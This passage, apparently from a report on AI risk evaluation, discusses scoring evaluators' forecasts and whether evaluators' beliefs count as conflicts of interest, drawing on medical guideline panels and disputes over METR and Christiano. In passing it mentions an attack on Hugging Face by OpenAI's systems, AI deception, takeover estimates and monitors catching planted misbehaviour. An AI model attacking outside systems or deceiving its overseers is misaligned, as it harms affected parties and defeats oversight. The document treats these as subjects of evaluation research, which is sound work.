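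None of this shows that the evaluator was incompetent. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and the evaluator revised the estimate in the right direction after the test. If Model K had failed the full trial, the same reasoning would have produced scores of 0.04 for the prior and 0.40 for the posterior.

The company can also use the record without accepting the evaluator's prior. A director who started at 2% would reach about 12% after the test, which is still over the limit. Anyone who started above about 1.6% and accepts the likelihood ratio of 7 should support restrictions, so a board could stop arguing about most priors and ask whether that ratio is right. A critic might think that many harmless models could solve 12 of these tasks. If a harmless model had a 35% chance of doing so instead of 10%, the ratio would be only 2.

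Setting the cut-off at 12 in advance stops the evaluator from moving it afterwards, but it loses some information, because 12 tasks then count the same as 20. The evaluator also had to think, before running the test, about what it could show. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that putting numbers on confidence in a safety case was difficult, but that the work of producing them could improve the case.

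A record like this also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The evaluator's 64% applies to Model K with the tools it had in the test. If the company gives the model better tools, everyone needs a new estimate.

### Vague claims, strategic answers and disasters that never happen

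The claim in the Model K record can be tested because it specifies a trial, someone else to run it and a deadline. A claim such as "Model K poses a low cyber risk" would have been compatible with almost any outcome. But ten test networks differ from a power grid, so a company could pass the precise test while the larger worry remains. Assessors can reduce this problem by recording several narrow claims and explaining separately how they bear on the wider claim.

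Forecasters can find excuses even for precise claims. Tetlock and Mellers warn that intelligence agencies could reclassify errors as "almost right" or "just off on timing", or improve their scores by adding easy questions. Suppose an evaluator averages a poor 0.30 on ten difficult forecasts, where lower is better, then adds 90 forecasts that a model will fail nearly impossible tasks. If each of these scores almost zero, the average falls to about 0.03. The simplest defence is to compare assessors only on questions that all of them answered.

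The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty because assessors can expect their best score when they state what they believe. An assessor who believes an event has a 20% chance and says so can expect to score 0.16. One who believes the same but says 5%, to please the company, can expect 0.1825. With events like these, it would take about 114 independent forecasts for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, so an evaluator worried about next year's contract may well report the lower probability anyway.

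Assessors might also exaggerate their initial worry to make a reassuring conclusion seem more impressive. Readers can check this with Bayes' rule. An assessor who claims to have gone from 40% to 1% after one clean result has treated that result as evidence of about 66 to 1, and should have to explain how the test could be that good.

Estimates of catastrophic risk are the hardest to score. An assessor who puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% will get a better Brier score in every year without one than an assessor who says 5%, even if 5% is correct. Twenty such years would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, with a likelihood ratio of less than 3 to 1. If the catastrophe then happened, it might leave nobody to correct the scores.

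Warnings can also prevent what they predict, which Tetlock and Mellers include among the common objections to scoring forecasts. If an evaluator warns of a 30% chance of a serious attack and the company adds safeguards in response, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Assessors can partly avoid this problem with conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an attack if the company releases the model without new safeguards. But if the company adds safeguards, nobody can score that forecast either.

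Another objection on their list is that forecasters may defend exaggerating a probability because missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. That is a good reason to be cautious, but not to write down the wrong number. An assessor who thinks the chance of disaster is 3%, and wants to hold the model back anyway, should write 3% and argue that the company's risk limit is too high. Readers could then dispute the estimate and the limit separately.

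Assessors can make forecasts about many of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, and those forecasts can be scored. For example, they can forecast whether a model has a certain ability, whether outside researchers will defeat its safeguards within a month, and how often a monitoring system will catch planted misbehaviour. A good record on these questions is some reason, but not a strong one, to trust an assessor's opinion on the last step, from a dangerous ability to an actual disaster, because there are no past outcomes to test that kind of judgment against. For that step, the assessor's written reasons are more useful than their probability estimate, since other experts can at least check the reasons for mistakes.

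## Whether a belief counts as a conflict of interest

A form like the one for Model K records what evaluators believe so that readers can take those beliefs into account. If a belief is also a conflict of interest, the evaluator might have to stand aside, as someone with shares in the company would. Medical researchers have argued for years about whether beliefs count as conflicts of interest. In AI, the answer affects whether people who have long warned about a danger, or long dismissed it, may judge it.

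### The argument in medicine

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled for Imperial Tobacco in a case about a lifelong smoker. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, and the experts on the other side were unpaid. The judge thought the unpaid experts were more biased because they had dedicated their careers to their research. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) start from this case and argue against the judge's reasoning. They regard training, experience and convictions as part of being a scientist, and propose three tests for distinguishing them from conflicts of interest.

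Bero and Grundy think beliefs don't meet three criteria for a conflict of interest. First, a person can in theory get rid of a conflict. A researcher can sell shares, for example, but can't unlearn a discipline. Second, a conflict pushes judgments in a consistent direction. Third, its influence can spread far beyond one person, as when tobacco companies distorted a whole body of research on second-hand smoke. Bero and Grundy do count some personal relationships as conflicts, because people usually favour their friends and can hand the work to someone else.

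Opponents of counting beliefs as conflicts of interest worry that a long list of "conflicts" makes the problem look unavoidable and weakens the will to deal with financial conflicts, where the evidence of harm is strongest. They also fear that such rules exclude people from one side only. Lenzer (2016), in *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?*, reported that the FDA had rejected advisers who raised concerns about the safety of drugs and devices but could not name one it had recused for being too enthusiastic.

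Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that beliefs can do as much damage as money. They cite religious views about embryos, which held back stem cell research in several countries, and consider this a wider effect than any single industry could have. They also point out that people who can't give up a belief can still declare it, discuss it or accept limits on their vote. They argue that if some rules have excluded people unfairly, the remedy is to apply the rules equally.

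Their most disturbing example is the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black American men's syphilis untreated to satisfy scientific curiosity. It shows that motives other than money can lead to terrible harm. But the remedies they propose are outside review, proper consent and a voice for the community, and disclosing the researchers' curiosity would not have protected the men.

The dispute continued in a *BMJ* debate, *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?* (Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues, 2018). Marc Rodwin, a professor of health law, argued there that the law has never treated every source of bias as a conflict of interest, only financial interests and divided duties, such as those of a doctor who enrols patients in the doctor's own trial. He added that researchers' publications reveal their intellectual leanings, which colleagues can then criticise, whereas financial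 ties are often hidden. Bauer et al. (2025) reviewed the literature and found general agreement that non-financial conflicts matter, but none on what to do about them.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing an assessor's belief with a stake in being right. The stake fits the definition of a conflict of interest much better than the belief does. An assessor who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous gains nothing from thinking so. But an assessor who has given that estimate to newspapers may lose face if the model turns out to be harmless, and so has an interest in one result.

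Bero and Grundy also judge an interest by whether its effect on results is predictable. They say nobody can predict which way a scientist's personal interests will push a result, but an AI risk assessor's prior pushes their estimate in a predictable direction. Readers therefore have good reason to want the prior disclosed, even if nobody calls it a conflict of interest.

### A guideline panel that restricted intellectual conflicts

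In 2010, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues described a conflict-of-interest policy for the American College of Chest Physicians' guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. According to Science Codex, the policy put equal emphasis on financial and intellectual conflicts. A specialist in research methods who had no important conflicts led each chapter. Experts with important conflicts could collect and interpret evidence but not develop the recommendations.

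Neumann, whose doctoral thesis followed the policy in practice, says the policy defined an intellectual conflict as an academic activity that could attach someone to a point of view, such as a grant, research or commentary "directly related to that recommendation". The policy did not ask panelists what they believed, which is harder for outsiders to check than activities like these.

Serious intellectual conflicts were concentrated in a minority of the panel, although Guyatt had told Healthy Debate (2012) that intellectual conflicts were "completely ubiquitous". Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues, in *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, analysed 4,030 disclosures by 102 panelists on 431 recommendations. The typical panelist declared no intellectual conflict serious enough to restrict voting. But 37 panelists had a serious intellectual conflict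 and no serious financial one on at least one recommendation, so a rule covering only financial conflicts would have let them vote on it.

The rule was hard to enforce. Neumann reports that most of the methodologists and leading subject experts interviewed thought chapters had followed the restrictions loosely. The panel settled nine of its 628 recommendations by anonymous vote at a final conference. On one, all 14 people with a conflict abstained. On seven others, between 5% and 33% of those with a conflict abstained, and on two of these the ineligible votes might have changed the result.

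Most of the conflicts researchers found in published papers for those votes were financial, so the failure is little evidence about beliefs in particular. The failure does matter for company boards, because private votes would protect directors from a colleague's pressure but would also let those who should abstain vote unnoticed. Someone would have to give ballots only to directors entitled to vote.

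The share of recommendations that the panel called "strong" fell from 64% in the previous edition to 33%. Some participants credited the policy, but the panel was also applying GRADE, a stricter method of grading evidence, and nobody can separate the two effects. The drop also doesn't necessarily mean that the recommendations improved.

Only five of the ten leading subject experts accepted that intellectual conflicts could cause bias, and one called the idea "just crap". Others complained that the policy overlooked the methodologists' own professional investment in GRADE. The complaint was fair, because methodologists can have preconceptions about methods, even though *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* describes them as often free from preconceptions. Neumann's account of the interviews discloses that three of its five authors had a strong investment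 in GRADE. AI evaluators could likewise state in one sentence which of them have a strong commitment related to the matter under study.

Even the sceptical experts valued having a methodologist without conflicts on each chapter. Putting one in charge seems to have worked better than silencing the experts. Excluding experts may also just move their influence elsewhere. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit* reports that the panel restricted the first author of an earlier edition because of financial and intellectual conflicts. That author remained the main consultant on blood clots to Canada's health accreditation body.

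The policy's definition would have some odd results in AI. Cotra has publicly argued that Anthropic crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research, so Cotra could present evidence on whether Anthropic's next model crosses it but could not take part in the decision. Hubinger's forecast about human extinction is less specific and harder to check, yet it would probably not count as a conflict in judging that model, because it isn't directly related to the threshold.

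### What critics of AI evaluators object to

Similar arguments about AI became much more hostile in September 2026. Amodei had just named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, and critics attacked it for its ties to effective altruism, whose supporters fund much of the work on AI risk. Barrabi's *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (2026) accused METR of promoting effective altruism and believing in open borders. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) also brought up the views of METR's chief executive on open borders.

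Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that leading voices in the Trump administration had made effective altruism a target. In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to Fortune (2025). Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics of the campaign called it a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

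An evaluator's opinion on immigration is irrelevant to whether a model can break into a computer network. The other complaints deserve an answer, but they involve several kinds of ties, which affect findings in different ways.

| Kind of tie | Example | Possible effect on a finding | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | An evaluator thinks AI could kill most people | A higher estimate of risk, especially if the evidence is ambiguous | Record a prior |
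| Social membership | Evaluators share friends and offices with AI company staff | Leniency towards friends, or shared assumptions about what is dangerous | Declare close relationships and reassign work |
| Funding | Gyges points to $10 million for METR from a RAND programme that the funder Coefficient Giving had supported | Depends on what the funder wants | Declare the money or refuse it |
| Past employment | Curi reports that an Anthropic employee left to work at METR | Leniency towards old colleagues, or a grudge | Declare it and require a cooling-off period |

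Critics who combine these ties make it harder to tell which way an evaluator might be biased. Foundation for Freedom Online calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator, which suggests METR would be too lenient. The foundation also complains that safety organisations produce and interpret alarming incidents, which suggests they would be too harsh. Either could be true, but a reader who hears only about "ties to effective altruism" can't tell whether to raise or lower METR's estimate.

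Gyges and Bak-Coleman make better arguments because they mostly leave beliefs out. Gyges's case would be just as strong if everyone at METR thought AI was safe. Bak-Coleman traces people's careers. For example, Page Hedley, the head of Guidelight, worked for OpenAI and for Longview, a charitable funder linked to effective altruism. These jobs are relevant to Hedley's independence, but they don't show what Hedley thinks about any particular model.

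A dispute in 2024 also involved a mix of beliefs and affiliations. Paul Christiano had helped develop a standard method for training AI models with human feedback, had worked at OpenAI, and had founded the nonprofit from which METR later split off. In March, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the US standards agency NIST were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the agency's new US AI Safety Institute because they feared his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department announced the appointment in April.

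Christiano had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at around 20%. That belief could affect which dangers the institute tested for, but because it was public, colleagues could challenge it. Christiano had also worked for OpenAI and once shared a house with Amodei, and these ties mattered more to whether the institute treated companies equally. The institute could have handled them by giving decisions about OpenAI and Anthropic to someone else, but it could not have excused Christiano from every question that a belief about AI might affect, because those questions made up most of the job.

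Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. Curi reports that Christiano is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is relevant, but so is when talks about the seat began. The marriage is a conflict of interest by Bero and Grundy's tests, whatever either spouse believes about AI, and METR can deal with it by keeping that investigator off future work on OpenAI.

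### The case for and against declaring beliefs

An assessor's beliefs influence which tests a team runs, before there are any results to interpret. Suppose a team can run ten tests. An assessor who considers AI deception far-fetched might use none of them to look for it, while one who fears it might use six. Readers of the report would see only the tests that the team ran, and a list of payments to the assessor would not explain the choice. Beliefs also matter when results are doubtful, because assessors with different priors can reach opposite decisions after the same test finds no problem.

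Optimism can distort an assessment as much as alarm can. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that extreme positions of both kinds drive the debate. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports on Trump's campaign against people who warn of AI doom. Anyone who regards the danger as a hoax has a prior close to zero, and should have to declare it if someone who puts the risk at 40% has to declare theirs.

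A rule that treats only alarm as a conflict of interest would skew the result downward. Suppose that, of ten assessors, three put the risk from a model at 2%, four at 10% and three at 40%. Their average is 16.6%. If a company or government removes the three most worried assessors as biased, the average falls to 6.6%. If its policy is to restrict models above 10%, the model now escapes restriction without any new evidence about it. Lenzer's findings about the FDA suggest that this could realistically happen.

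The strongest objection is that declarations could become belief tests for jobs. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration has cast effective altruists as the enemy. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reports that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, are reporting informally to a White House office. Officials there could use staff members' declared risk estimates to get rid of anyone who seemed too worried, and a later administration could use them against optimists.

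Assessors who expect their beliefs to count as a conflict of interest would pretend to be neutral, for example by reporting a 5% risk whatever they thought. People who have never said anything about AI risk might also look impartial when they simply haven't studied it. Bero and Grundy warn that people who claim to be neutral gain a privileged position, although they have interests of their own. In AI, that could favour a newcomer over someone who has studied the question for ten years.

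Labels also reveal private matters without telling readers much. Wiersma and colleagues ask what it would mean for a researcher to declare being a "feminist". "Effective altruist" is no clearer, since it covers people who give to malaria charities and have no firm opinion about AI. Excluding people with known views would also remove much of the expertise. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* makes this point about medicine, where the people who know most about a treatment often have conflicts because they did the research on it. The loss would be greater in AI, which has so few specialist evaluators.

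These objections are convincing reasons not to ask assessors about their politics, philosophy or friends' opinions, and not to bar people because of their answers. They are weaker reasons not to ask how probable assessors think the claim under test is, because assessors need such an estimate to do their work.

### Narrower rules

Assessors could declare only their beliefs about the claim under test. For a hacking test, they would state how likely they think it is that the model can break into the target networks, and how reliable they think the test is. They would not need to declare broader views, such as those on open borders or effective altruism. Wiersma and colleagues suggest a similar limit for sensitive personal facts, which members of a drug committee would declare only if they bore on the decision, with controls on who could read the declaration. A sealed forecast would give assessors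 some of the same protection.

Under this rule, assessors would disclose the prior that most affects how they read the result. They would not disclose the beliefs that led the team to test for hacking and not deception, because they would state priors only on the questions they tested. The team could partly fix this by listing the risks it considered but did not test, with each member's rough estimate of their probability. The rule would still depend on honesty, because an assessor who fears for their job can understate a probability on a narrow question as easily as on a broad one.

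A rule could instead cover **published positions**, much as the chest physicians' policy did. Assessors would list the papers, posts and interviews where they took a side on the claim. This would identify people with a reputation at stake, and officials would find it hard to abuse because the information is already public. Others could check the list, but what they found would depend on how the rule defined a conflict. Researchers who went through 1,438 papers for the blood-clot votes found two intellectual conflicts, partly because they counted only people who had co-written a trial directly bearing on the recommendation.

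Rodwin's point that publications reveal people's leanings applies less well to AI companies, because many of their staff never publish an opinion on the risks. An employee who has privately thought for years that the danger is negligible would have nothing to list, while Hubinger would have a good deal. The rule would reveal more about outspoken assessors than quiet ones, and might discourage people from stating their views publicly.

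The remaining option is to **balance the panel without publishing anyone's views**. Bero and Grundy describe how a panel that awards research grants could do this. Candidates write a short statement of their background and how it might affect their decisions, choosing which personal details to include. The organisers look for missing or overrepresented perspectives and adjust the membership. Afterwards they publish a summary of the statements. A separate process covers financial conflicts, under which the chair has none and fewer than half the members have any.

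In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum proposes a version of this for organisations, asking companies to embed several evaluators with differing viewpoints. This would help catch mistakes that a team makes because its members all think alike, but not mistakes that the whole field shares, which are a real possibility when so many people in it have worked for or been funded by the same few organisations.

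Someone also has to decide what counts as balance. If four in five qualified evaluators think a danger is serious, a random panel of five will include no doubters about a third of the time. Giving doubters half the seats would prevent that, but would make expert opinion look evenly split when it isn't. A company could also "balance" a panel between people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 1%. The company should therefore not choose the panel. Whoever does has to see the evaluators' private statements, so some risk of a belief test remains.

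A panel could reduce that risk by collecting priors on the claim after choosing its members and publishing the numbers without names. Readers who saw 2%, 10%, 10% and 40% would know how far the panel disagreed at the start, and could compare this with its final estimates. Colleagues in a team of four would probably guess who wrote 40%, but guessing would be much harder with 20 assessors from several organisations.
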